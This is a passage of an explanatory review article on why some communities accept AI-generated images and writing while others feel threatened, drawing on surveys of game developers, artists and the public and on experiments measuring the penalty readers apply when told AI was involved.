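# Why AI-generated content seems harmless to some communities and threatening to others

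## What is being judged, who judges it, and what closeness means

AI-generated content is text, images, music or video produced wholly or largely by a generative AI model at a person's request. Since about 2022 it has spread through social media, online shops, offices and hobby groups. Some groups share a generated picture for fun, while others remove the same picture and ban similar ones.

To build an image model, a developer collects a very large number of existing pictures, usually with captions, and adds random noise to them. Each time the model attempts to remove the noise, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, until they capture how words go with shapes, colours and styles. When someone types a request, called a prompt, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, working towards a picture that fits the words. Text models learn by predicting what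 comes next in existing writing, and they write by making such predictions repeatedly.

A prompt can specify a style as well as a subject. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel, 2025) mentions the digital artist Greg Rutkowski, whose name was among the world's most popular prompts in 2022. It also notes that scholars have no agreed definition of "AI art" and that some in the humanities refuse to call any of it art.

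The words "wholly or largely" are hard to apply because a great deal of work is now partly generated. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* covers audio, images, video and text. According to the law firm Freshfields, its first draft required those who publish certain kinds of material to label it as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", but the final version moved away from this distinction. Yet eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* describes separate official icons for fully generated and partially modified content. There is no clear line between the two, so a community that writes a rule about "AI content" has to draw its own.

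### One picture in four places

Suppose someone types a sentence and a few seconds later gets a photorealistic picture of a small owl standing on a deer's head in falling snow. The person posts it in four places.

On a joke forum, someone posts an AI-generated picture of a deer with a caption about its passport photo. The joke is in the caption, which a person wrote, and nobody there would have hired a painter to illustrate it. The threat to the forum is volume, because if such pictures take seconds to make, a few keen posters can crowd out everyone else.

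Members of an illustrators' forum sell pictures like this one. A client who can generate an owl and a deer for the price of a subscription may never commission them, and the model may have learned from the members' own portfolios. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) lists the harms that creative workers have named: damaged reputations, lost income, plagiarism, copyright problems and fewer jobs. Suspicion also harms artists, because each generated picture passed off as a painting makes people a little more likely to doubt real paintings. One artist in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) now records the making of most pieces, for fear of being falsely accused of using AI.

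In a marketplace for handmade goods, the owl is sold as a print to buyers who pay partly for the hours someone spent on the work. If the seller calls the print hand-painted, that is ordinary deception. Even if the seller describes it honestly, the print competes with the work of people who need a week for each picture, and it stretches the meaning of "handmade", which the whole marketplace relies on.

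The wildlife-photography group worries about a different harm, one that doesn't require anyone to lose money. In this group, the picture amounts to a claim that an owl once landed on a deer and that someone was there to see it. Members who believe it learn something false about owls, and those who find out it was AI-generated doubt the next unusual photo even when it is real.

An honest "made with AI" label would help some of these four communities much more than others. It would protect buyers in the marketplace and remove the deception in the wildlife group, where the picture would then only be off topic. It would do nothing for the illustrator who has lost a client, and hardly anyone on the joke forum would care about it.

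The owl example is invented, but ratings from scientific illustration also vary with where an image appears. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (2026), experts rated how acceptable it is to let AI improve the look of scientific images. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average ratings were 2.21 for social media posts, 1.33 for grant proposals and 0.96 for research papers. Readers of research papers, like the wildlife group, treat images as evidence.

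*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (Dolese, 2026) offers a more general account of why people mind. It proposes that viewers value a work by reconstructing the human performance behind it, including the intention and effort, and that a generated picture disrupts this reconstruction. On this account, people who see the AI as a tool or a collaborator can still find a human maker behind the work, while people who see it as a threat cannot. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Its account fits the illustrators well but does less to explain the reaction of the wildlife photographers, who want a true record and would object just as much to a skilled forgery made by hand.

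### Four kinds of closeness

Being "near" AI-generated content can mean at least four things, and a person can be near in one way and distant in another, so nearness alone may not explain who minds the content.

Personal stake is what someone stands to gain or lose from the content, in income, status or control over their own work. It differs from having a low opinion of AI. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* separates general doubts about ethics or reliability from the belief that AI may harm one's own opportunities or standing. Someone may think image generators are unfair but have nothing to lose from them, while a shop owner who uses them to save money on pictures stands to gain.

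People do not always react as expected, even when their jobs are threatened. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described older experiments in which participants imagined employers replacing staff with robots or other people. Robot replacements upset participants more than human ones when other people's jobs were at stake, but less when the job was their own. One explanation is that being replaced by a person hurts one's sense of worth more. The losses were imagined and involved robots rather than image generators, but the reversal suggests that someone's stake alone is not enough to predict their view.

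Craft knowledge is what a person has learned from making or closely studying such works, such as how feathers lie, how snow scatters light, or how a small owl perches. A retired illustrator has plenty of it but no income at risk, while an agency's picture buyer may have little craft knowledge but an income at risk. Craft knowledge also doesn't necessarily make people hostile to AI. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) cites earlier research in which experienced visual professionals, confident of their originality, were more likely to see generative AI as an assistant.

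Researchers often cannot separate the effect of knowing a craft from the effect of having something to lose. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, scientists who use visualisations accepted AI alterations more readily than scientists who create them, with average ratings of 2.31 and 1.66. Professional roles made little difference to ratings of alterations made by people, so the gap had something to do with AI. But those who create images probably know more about them and also have more to lose, and either could explain the gap.

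Contact means first-hand experience of AI tools or their output. In *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, Xiong, Hou and Ding found that students with more exposure to AI were less biased against AI works. Familiarity may reduce bias, or people who already like AI may seek it out.

The last kind of closeness is the relation to the sender. A birthday poem from a sister loses much if a model wrote it, while the same poem from a supermarket loses little. Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, interviewed 20 people from Mastodon and Bluesky, two social networks that spread control among many users and operators. One participant saw that a tool that expands notes into a post could help people who had been afraid to write, but wondered whether the result was still "their voice".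 Interviewees were often more comfortable with grammar correction, which leaves the sender's message mostly intact.

Psychologists use a broader concept, psychological distance, that resembles closeness but needs separate treatment. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, measure distance from the self, here and now, along four dimensions: time, space, social distance and how hypothetical something is. The theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that are farther away. For example, they would associate a wedding next year with love and good clothes, but think about how to get from the hotel to a wedding tomorrow. Because the theory concerns abstraction, it does not by itself predict whether people will like or fear what comes near. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*,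 tested its central claim on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions and found little support. The four dimensions are still useful for describing how something can be remote, but they are a weak basis for explaining why a distant audience tolerates AI pictures.

### Realistic and symbolic threat

This field's terms for threat come from research on prejudice between human groups. *Prejudice toward immigrants to Spain and Israel* (Stephan, Ybarra and colleagues, 1998) tests whether several kinds of perceived threat predict attitudes to immigrants. These include realistic threats, which concern a group's power, resources and well-being, and symbolic threats, which arise from differences in values. A later chapter, *Intergroup Threats* (Stephan and Stephan, 2016), defines a realistic threat as one of tangible harm, broadly interpreted to include economic loss, theft, embarrassment and feeling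 inept. People can perceive either kind of threat, and act on it, whether or not the danger exists.

Realistic and symbolic threats can add up. In one experiment in *The Effects of Feeling Threatened on Attitudes Toward Immigrants*, students read that an immigrant group posed realistic threats, symbolic threats, both or neither. Their attitudes toward the group were most negative when they read that it posed both.

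When applied to AI, a realistic threat is a perceived danger to income, jobs, safety or resources. A symbolic threat, which some researchers call an identity threat, is a perceived danger to identity, values or the sense of what makes people special. For the illustrator, the lost commission is a realistic threat, and the thought that making a picture no longer takes someone who can draw is a symbolic one. Someone who has never sold a picture can feel the symbolic threat just as strongly.

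Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, measured both realistic and symbolic threat. They showed 138 people a nine-second clip of a basketball and a hoop, and told them that either an AI model or a professional video maker had made it. Half saw a flawless clip, which was the same whichever source was named, and half saw a faulty one. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements, for example that AI is causing more job losses (realistic threat) or that it threatens human uniqueness (symbolic threat). Naming AI as the source raised average symbolic threat from 3.53 to 4.20 on a seven-point scale, but had no statistically reliable effect on realistic threat.

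One would expect that result if a clip of a basketball unsettles people's ideas about human skill without threatening anyone's income. But the sample was small, and the two scores were closely correlated (0.80, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so the distinction is less clear in people's answers than in theory.

Feeling threatened does not determine what a person will do. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, a study of psychologists in Britain's National Health Service, acknowledges that generative AI can seem both useful and threatening to the same person. A statistical model without identity threat explained 78.3% of the variation in the psychologists' intention to use the technology, and adding identity threat raised that to 78.7%.

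Gabbiadini and colleagues treat AI as the rival group, on the grounds that people often respond socially to machines that behave in human-like ways. But an illustrator may equally be angry at people, such as those who post generated pictures or the companies that sell the generators. Stephan and Stephan's theory applies to that kind of quarrel without having to be extended to machines.

### Three kinds of evidence

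An opinion survey with a well-drawn sample shows how common a view is and how far illustrators, say, differ from accountants. It does not show why they differ, since the two professions also differ in income, age and much else. People's opinions of "AI" in general may also be a poor guide to what they do when they see a particular piece of AI-generated content, such as the owl. Interviews are better at bringing out reasons, but 20 volunteers can show only that a worry exists, not how many people share it.

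In a label experiment, researchers show people the same work and vary only whether they say a human or an AI made it. They assign the labels at random, so a difference in average ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the label. Researchers call that difference the label effect, or the AI disclosure penalty.

Malecki and colleagues ran an experiment with 470 people in the United States. AI made all the pictures, but one group read that they were by a human artist, with a short invented biography, while another read that they were by AI. A third group saw no pictures, which provided a baseline for opinions of AI. The AI label lowered appreciation of the art but had no detectable effect on how threatening people found AI.

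Experiments like this provide little evidence about a client who stops calling or a forum that receives a thousand AI-generated owls a week. They also label the content prominently, but some participants still miss the label. Gabbiadini and colleagues excluded 37 of 175 participants for failing a simple check on who had made the video. Many more people may miss the label on a busy feed.

Records of behaviour (blocks, sales, removals, departures) show what people did when no researcher was asking. Early in 2026 the developers of Bluesky released Attie, an AI tool for building custom feeds, and its account soon became the second-most-blocked on the network. The blocks are strong evidence of annoyance, but they cannot establish that an "anti-AI" user base was the cause, as news coverage claimed. They also leave out people who disliked Attie and did nothing. When Mahinpei and colleagues asked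 people on such networks for their reasons, the interviewees set conditions rather than rejecting AI outright. They cared about who controls the tool, whether users can switch it off, and whether it replaces conversation between people. Some welcomed AI for translation or for describing images to blind users.

### Reading the numbers

Percentage points measure the gap between two percentages. If support for labelling AI pictures rises from 40% to 50% of a forum's members, it has risen by 10 percentage points. Headline writers can instead call this a 25% rise if that sounds better, because 10 is a quarter of 40.

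Results from studies that use different rating scales are usually compared using a standardised effect size called *d*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If one group gives the owl an average of 6 out of 10, another group, told that AI made it, gives it 5, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even at 0.5, the two groups overlap heavily. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 31% of the higher-rating group would still score the owl below the other group's average.

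The test of psychological distance shows how much sample size can matter. The original study of distance in time reported a *d* of 0.92, but when Calderon and colleagues repeated it with nearly 3,000 people, they got 0.08. Sample size also matters for null results. Malecki and colleagues had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.29, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect on perceived threat.

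Odds ratios appear where the answer is yes or no. Suppose 50 of 100 illustrators and 20 of 100 readers want AI pictures banned. The illustrators' odds are 50 to 50, or 1, and the readers' are 20 to 80, or 0.25, so the odds ratio is 4. Illustrators are two and a half times as likely as readers to want a ban (50% against 20%), not four times as likely. Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of likelihoods exaggerates the difference between groups, and the exaggeration grows as the opinion becomes more common.

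## How opinions of generative AI differ between groups

The video game industry is a good place to see how opinions of generative AI vary with a person's job, because the people who draw a game and the people who sell it depend on the same product. *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,300 people in the industry by the organisers of the Game Developers Conference, an annual trade event. Of these, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, 30% a mixed one and 7% a positive one.

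### Makers and managers in the games industry

The people who make the games were the most hostile to generative AI. In visual and technical arts, 64% called its impact negative, as did 63% in game design and narrative and 59% in programming. Executives and business operations staff were more favorable, but only 19% of them called the impact positive. Business operations staff were also the least likely to have lost a job in the previous year (8%), while game designers were the most likely (20%), so some of the difference in opinion may come from a bad job market rather than from AI itself.

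Managers and business staff also use the tools more. Overall, 36% of respondents used generative AI in their work, compared with 58% of business professionals, 47% of upper management and 29% of staff lower down. The survey measured use rather than knowledge, so its figures don't support the organisers' claim that people in the industry seem to like generative AI less the more they know about it. Some of the heaviest users are also among the least hostile.

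People who use the tools do not necessarily approve of them. One senior artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." A marketing manager in Canada who speaks out against AI admitted trying out marketing ideas on ChatGPT. Most users also do not make game content with the tools. Among users, 81% use them for research or brainstorming, and only 19%, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, generate assets (the pictures, models and sounds that go into a game).

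The share calling the impact negative rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, while the share calling it positive fell from 21% to 13% and then 7%. GDC warns that it changed the survey in 2026, and that reliable year-on-year comparisons will have to wait until 2027. It refined its questions, looked for more respondents outside the United States, and brought in more investors, marketers and support staff. If these groups are as friendly to AI as others in business roles, including them should have made the average answer more positive, yet it became much more negative. The changes make the size of the latest jump uncertain, but its direction is easier to believe.

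### AI experts, artists and the public

AI researchers have more contact with the technology than almost anyone, and they are far more hopeful about it than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, ran in 2024. Of the 1,013 AI experts surveyed, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the 5,410 members of the public. The gap was wider when people were asked about themselves, with 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expecting AI to benefit them personally.

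The gap between experts and the public varies by subject. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report, 48% of experts and 20% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on arts and entertainment. The figures are 18% and 10% for news, and 11% and 9% for elections. Experts are also about as worried as the public that people will get inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%). An AI researcher might well enjoy the owl picture on the joke forum but object to it in the wildlife group.

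Pew recruits its public panel by random sampling of home addresses and weights the answers to match the population. Its experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied. Men were more hopeful than women, especially among the experts (63% against 36%). Judging by these percentages, about three quarters of the experts were men. This explains little of the gap between the experts and the public, because even the female experts (36%) were more hopeful than the men in the public sample (22%).

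Working in technology does not seem to be enough to produce this optimism. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared 76 people who research or build AI with 212 members of the public. About 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ reliably from those of the rest of that group. The AI practitioners' answers did differ from the public's, particularly on creativity. Both groups mostly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, but 74% of the public rejected it strongly, compared with 32% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of ideas as creative, while other people also expect intention.

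In India, researchers surveyed 119 artists with master's-level training and 119 AI developers about AI art. On five-point scales, the two groups differed by 1.02 points on ownership and 1.24 points on how the public perceives AI art. The artists wanted limited copyright and lower prices for AI art, while the developers favoured full copyright protection and equal prices, under certain conditions.

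The researchers found no statistically reliable difference between artists and developers on authorship or market impact, and both groups supported light regulation written specifically for AI art. These points of agreement are somewhat uncertain because, with 119 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for matched pairs, such as the same person before and after a treatment, which was the wrong test unless they matched each artist with a developer. The two large gaps would probably still appear with a better test.

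### Marketers, creators and consumers

Another widely quoted gap comes from a survey of 4,000 consumers, 1,000 creators and 1,000 senior marketers in Britain and the United States, commissioned by Billion Dollar Boy (2025). It found that 73% of marketers and 78% of creators think AI-made creator content performs better than the traditional kind, while only 26% of consumers prefer it. Billion Dollar Boy is a marketing agency that runs campaigns with online creators, some of them made with generative AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

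Those percentages measure different things. According to a note in the agency's report, "performs better" refers to efficiency, and a marketer can find AI content cheap and quick without liking it more. Two other survey questions allow a fairer comparison. On whether AI had improved the quality of creator content, 77% of marketers, 82% of creators and 38% of consumers agreed. On whether AI was a positive disruptive force in the creator economy, the shares were 70%, 73% and 31%. Consumers were about 40 points less likely to agree in both cases, so the headline is right about the direction of the difference, although it rests on a poor comparison.

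The trend in the same data is harder to accept. Consumer preference for AI-made creator content supposedly fell from 60% in 2023 to 26% in 2025, yet the share of consumers who thought AI had improved quality rose slightly, from 35% to 38%. The agency attributes the drop to a flood of low-quality AI content. But it also describes consumers in 2023 as largely unfamiliar with the technology, which makes their preference that year a weak baseline.

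The three groups nearly agree about trust. According to the trade site Net Influencer, 52% of consumers, 55% of creators and 48% of marketers in the survey thought generative AI had reduced consumers' trust in creator content. Many creators therefore seem to welcome generative AI even though they believe it makes their audiences more suspicious.

Like game artists, these creators make content for a living, but their opinions of AI are almost the opposite. More than three quarters of them said AI had lightened their workload and increased their potential earnings. A creator who runs a one-person business benefits directly from the time AI saves, while the studio may get that benefit when the artist is an employee.

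### Society and self

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. Respondents were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on themselves. For society, 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

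People worry more about AI's effect on other people's lives than on their own, so nearness does not explain their fear. This may be because they know their own jobs and habits well but get much of what they know about AI's effect on society from the news. A retired person can also, without contradiction, expect AI to damage elections or other people's work while leaving their own days much the same.

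People may also be calm because they have not noticed a risk. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes an earlier study of image generators, in which people knew about risks to society such as job losses but were "oblivious" to risks to themselves, such as legal trouble over copyright. The paper does not show that Pew's respondents made the same mistake, but a low level of personal worry does not prove that the danger is low.

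The answer options in a survey can create or hide a gap of this kind. In Pew's 2024 survey, 35% of the public expected AI to have a negative effect on the country and 43% expected it to harm them personally, which looks like the opposite pattern. But the question about the country let people answer "equally positive and negative", and 33% did, while responses to the personal question fell into only three categories, benefit, harm and not sure. Both questions in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) offered the same answers, including the mixed one, so the 2026 figures are the better guide.

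Contact with AI does not predict people's expectations very well either, as a few groups from the same survey show.

| US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots | Society: positive | Society: negative | Self: positive | Self: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 16% | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% | 17% | 28% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% | 17% | 32% |
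| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% | 34% | 24% |

Adults under 30 and upper-income adults are equally likely to use chatbots (66%), but the younger group is more likely to expect a bad effect on themselves than a good one, while the upper-income group is more likely to expect a good one. The groups overlap, and Pew did not ask people the reasons for their answers. A reasonable guess is that people with secure, well-paid jobs expect to benefit from the tools, while people starting out expect to compete with them. People who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than those who had heard a little to expect a good personal effect (29% against 17%), but 31% of each group expected a bad one.

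Across these surveys, AI researchers, marketers, online creators and game artists all have close contact with generative AI, but game artists are mostly hostile to it while the other groups are mostly hopeful. Personal stake fits this pattern better than contact does, since the hopeful groups tend to gain from the technology. But people also choose their work, and someone who detests AI is unlikely to present a paper at an AI conference, so some of the experts' optimism may predate their careers rather than result from them.

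### Who answers, and what the question asks

Surveys of video game players give very different results. Quantic Foundry (2025), a market research firm, found that 85% of 1,799 players had a negative attitude to generative AI in games, and 63% chose the most negative answer. theGeek.games' *Most Players Do Not Care Much About Generative AI in Video Games* reports a survey by Circana in which just over 25% of US players said they would be less likely to buy a game that used it, and more than half were neutral. Outlook Respawn's *Do Gamers Care About GenAI* reports that another firm, MIDiA, found 60% neutral, 19% negative and 20% positive.

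The results differ partly because the surveys reached different people. Quantic Foundry's respondents had chosen to fill in a questionnaire about their motives for playing and then volunteered for more questions, so they probably care about games more than most players do. The questions also differed. Quantic Foundry asked about attitudes, while Circana asked about buying, and many people buy things they partly disapprove of. MIDiA's neutral players were neutral as long as the finished game was good, a condition that removed one of the main objections before anyone answered. Bloomberg Law's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) calls PC gamers "obstinately hostile", which may be true of the most committed players but wrong about the rest.

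How a survey recruits participants can affect its results even more than their expertise does. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and SurveySwap. In their sample, 77% of the public expected AI to be bad for society in the longer term, compared with 40% in Pew's 2026 survey. Even among their AI practitioners, the figure was 51%. The samples also came from different countries, with Loakman and Lin's mostly from Europe. Pew did not survey experts in 2026, but in its 2024 surveys, as in Loakman and Lin's, experts were more hopeful than the public, and this shared pattern is more informative than any single percentage.

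Volunteers for interviews can be even less typical. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, explicitly sought people with positive or negative attitudes to generative AI, but mostly critics volunteered. The participants' average attitude was 2.13 on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 5, and they typically reported never using it.

Opinions about AI's effect on an industry or a country also differ from opinions about a single picture. A game artist can think generative AI is ruining the business and still find an AI-generated picture of an owl charming. Pew's respondents may not have been thinking of pictures. When Pew asked what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and only 7% images and videos.

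People tend to give milder answers when asked about the tools themselves. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that attitudes to ChatGPT and image generators were generally neutral to positive, especially among people who used them casually or creatively. These users still worried about jobs, privacy and the use of artists' work, and their worries varied with occupation. This is consistent with the game developers' answers, because people can enjoy a tool and still disapprove of its effect on their profession.

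### Disagreement within groups

Averages for "artists" or "gamers" hide a lot of disagreement. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) warns against treating artists as a single group in the debate over AI. AI experts are also divided. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

In several of these groups, younger people are more negative about generative AI than older people. In Quantic Foundry's survey, 3% of players aged 13 to 17 had a positive attitude to generative AI in games, compared with 22% of those aged 45 and over. GDC's organisers surveyed about 50 students and 100 educators, and found that 57% of the students thought generative AI was bad for the industry, while 53% of the educators called its impact mixed. The student sample is tiny, but the result agrees with Pew's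 much larger survey, in which adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group.

Players who cared most about story or design were slightly more hostile to generative AI. The correlation was −0.12 in each case, so either preference accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in attitudes. What the AI is used for matters more. Players objected most to AI-made art, music and dialogue. When the AI only adjusted a game's difficulty to suit the player, 26% were positive and 24% neutral.

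Artists also distinguish between kinds of AI. *ORIBA* (2025) tested a role-play chatbot with artists who invent their own characters. On average, they rated AI dialogue systems 4.07 and image generators 3.07, and they disagreed more about image generators (a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 0.61). Some were neutral about AI-written text because it didn't affect the part of their work they loved. Another artist, also neutral about text models, said she would not change her mind about AI-generated visuals until the question of authorship was settled.

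## How learning that AI was involved changes people's judgement

Readers who have never sold fiction still tend to rate a story lower when they believe AI wrote it. They have no income from fiction to protect, so personal stake cannot fully explain why people dislike AI-generated content.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) is one of the clearest demonstrations that people rate the same story lower when they believe AI was involved. Each of 1,572 participants read one of five stories that had won prizes in a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. They were randomly told that the story was by an AI model, by a participant in an earlier study, or by a participant in an earlier study working with an AI model, and then rated how appealing it was. Compared with stories credited to a person alone, ratings were 0.39 points lower both for stories credited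 to AI and for stories credited to a person working with AI. Flaws in AI writing cannot explain the drop, because people wrote all five stories.

This was the last of 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in total. The other 15 used text from ChatGPT. Learning of AI's involvement lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% across the series, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. At that rate, a story that would get 5 out of 7 as a person's work would get about 4.7 as an AI's. The drop is modest, but the researchers were surprised by how hard it was to get rid of.

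### Attempts to remove the penalty

Raj and colleagues used most of their experiments to look for conditions that would shrink the penalty. They tried poems and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, cheerful and sad subjects, and human, animal, alien and robot characters. Alien characters seemed to shrink it in one experiment, but not in the next. It made no difference whether people judged a text's coherence rather than its artistry, or whether they first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or reasoning abilities.

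In another experiment, the researchers gave the AI a name, a gender and a portrait. This made the penalty larger, but the increase did not appear in two repeats of the experiment. Describing the AI as a tool used by a person did not reduce the penalty, so writers who use AI for only part of their work may still face it. The size of the penalty did not vary consistently with participants' demographics or familiarity with AI tools.

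The researchers' preferred explanation for the penalty is that AI involvement makes a text seem less authentic. In every experiment that measured authenticity, people rated the text lower on it when they thought AI was involved. Once the researchers adjusted for those ratings, in effect comparing people who found the text equally authentic, the label no longer made a reliable difference. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but only measured authenticity. Someone who enjoys a story less for some other reason may also call it less authentic. In some of the experiments, adjusting for other impressions, such as how much effort the writer had made or how well they understood feelings, also removed the difference.

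The data come from March 2023 to June 2024, when ChatGPT was new to many people and wrote less well than current models. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early draft by the same researchers, found no meaningful penalty for short stories. The penalty may have grown as the novelty wore off, although the later experiments also used different and probably better writing samples. Berg and his colleagues consider it an open question whether the penalty will last. Raj also pointed out, in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the experiments held the text constant, so they cannot show whether AI writes well or badly.

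### How much the effect varies

In visual art, the label effect usually has the same direction but is less consistent. De Rooij (2025) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*. Knowing that AI was involved had small negative effects on perception, such as how colourful a picture looked, and on emotion, such as how beautiful people found it. The effect on meaning, which includes judgements of a work's depth and creativity, was moderate. The result for perception is the least certain because it rests on six studies, compared with 27 for emotion and 26 for meaning.

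The size of the effect varied so much between studies that de Rooij thinks it is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to art. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that older participants reacted more strongly than younger ones, and that online experiments found a stronger bias than those in laboratories or galleries. The bias against pictures of recognisable things was weaker than the bias against abstract ones in judgements of meaning, but stronger in emotional response. De Rooij also warned that many of the studies presented AI as an artist working alone, which may provoke fears of machines replacing people. Artists more often use AI as one of their materials, so the studies may exaggerate how people react to such work.

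*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested how authorship labels affect judgements of literary style. It used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers had the AI model GPT-4 write rival versions for 30 of these styles, then asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. Without labels, people chose the AI version 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the labels were swapped, so that the AI version appeared to be Queneau's.

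The researchers measured bias as the gap between the last two figures, which is 13.7 percentage points. This measure is generous because the labels on both passages change at once. The AI versions did 7.5 points worse with correct labels than with no labels. The human label also named Queneau, so some people may have been deferring to a famous author. The bias was about as large with plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but the researchers tried these only on AI judges.

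Those judges were 13 AI models that faced the same choices as the human participants. They chose the AI version 29.8% of the time under correct labels and 64.1% under swapped ones, a bias of 34.3 percentage points. An AI model has no livelihood to lose, so its bias must come from something else. Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorb it during training, from human culture and from the human preferences that developers use to shape the models' answers. They also found that a judge could treat the same feature of a passage as a strength under one label and a weakness under the other.

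*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller test of short fiction, found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote two cheerful stories of about 200 words. Some readers were told that the author was "J. Taylor", some that it was Claude, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 for the supposed human, 4.52 for the AI and 4.37 with no author named.

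This result fits the larger series better than it first appears to. The gap of 0.20 points is about 4% of the human author's rating, not far from the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found. With 254 participants, Todasco and Cesare could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, so their data are compatible with a small penalty or with none. The analysis excluded another 43 people who had failed to identify the stated author, although they had seen the name just before reading. Readers who pay so little attention to a byline are unlikely to rate a text lower because of it.

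### Less effort

One possible cause is that people think AI-generated work took less effort. When quality is hard to judge, people often treat effort as a sign of it, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* explains that this usually works, since a painting or book that took longer is often better, but that it can mislead people about work that came quickly through inspiration.

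Labels strongly affect how much effort readers think went into a story. Todasco and Cesare's readers estimated that the human author had spent 148 minutes on the story and the AI six minutes. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew that AI had written it (a correlation of 0.37).

But if lower effort reduces enjoyment as strongly as that correlation suggests, cutting the estimate by more than 95% should have lowered the ratings more. Part of the correlation may arise because people who enjoy a story assume that it took a long time. Raj and colleagues' data support the effort account more strongly. In two of their experiments, the AI label became a slight advantage once they adjusted for perceived effort, which means comparing people who thought the same effort had gone into a text.

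People may also think less of a creator for putting in little effort, even when they don't think less of the work. McGuire, in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, reports three experiments and a field survey that compared work by a person and an AI with work by two people. Evaluators found no reliable difference between the works, but they thought less of creators who had worked with AI and believed they had put in less effort. If someone posts the owl picture in an illustrators' forum, members might admire the picture and still lose respect for the person who posted it.

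Effort also seems to matter outside the laboratory. Prolific, which recruits research participants, summarises a study by Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) of AI disclosures on social media, including engagement data from TikTok. Disclosures reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less connected to creators who seemed to have made less effort. Creators could soften the effect by showing that they had worked hard. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that disclosing AI use in advertisements cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The drop was larger for handmade products, whose buyers pay partly for someone's time, and smaller when an advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines.

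### No mind behind the work

People may also value AI-generated work less because they think nobody meant anything by it. If so, the penalty should grow when viewers look for meaning. In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI-generated paintings that people in a pretest could not reliably tell from human ones. Before each painting appeared, participants had to click on its supposed source, "Human" or "AI", so that they would notice the label.

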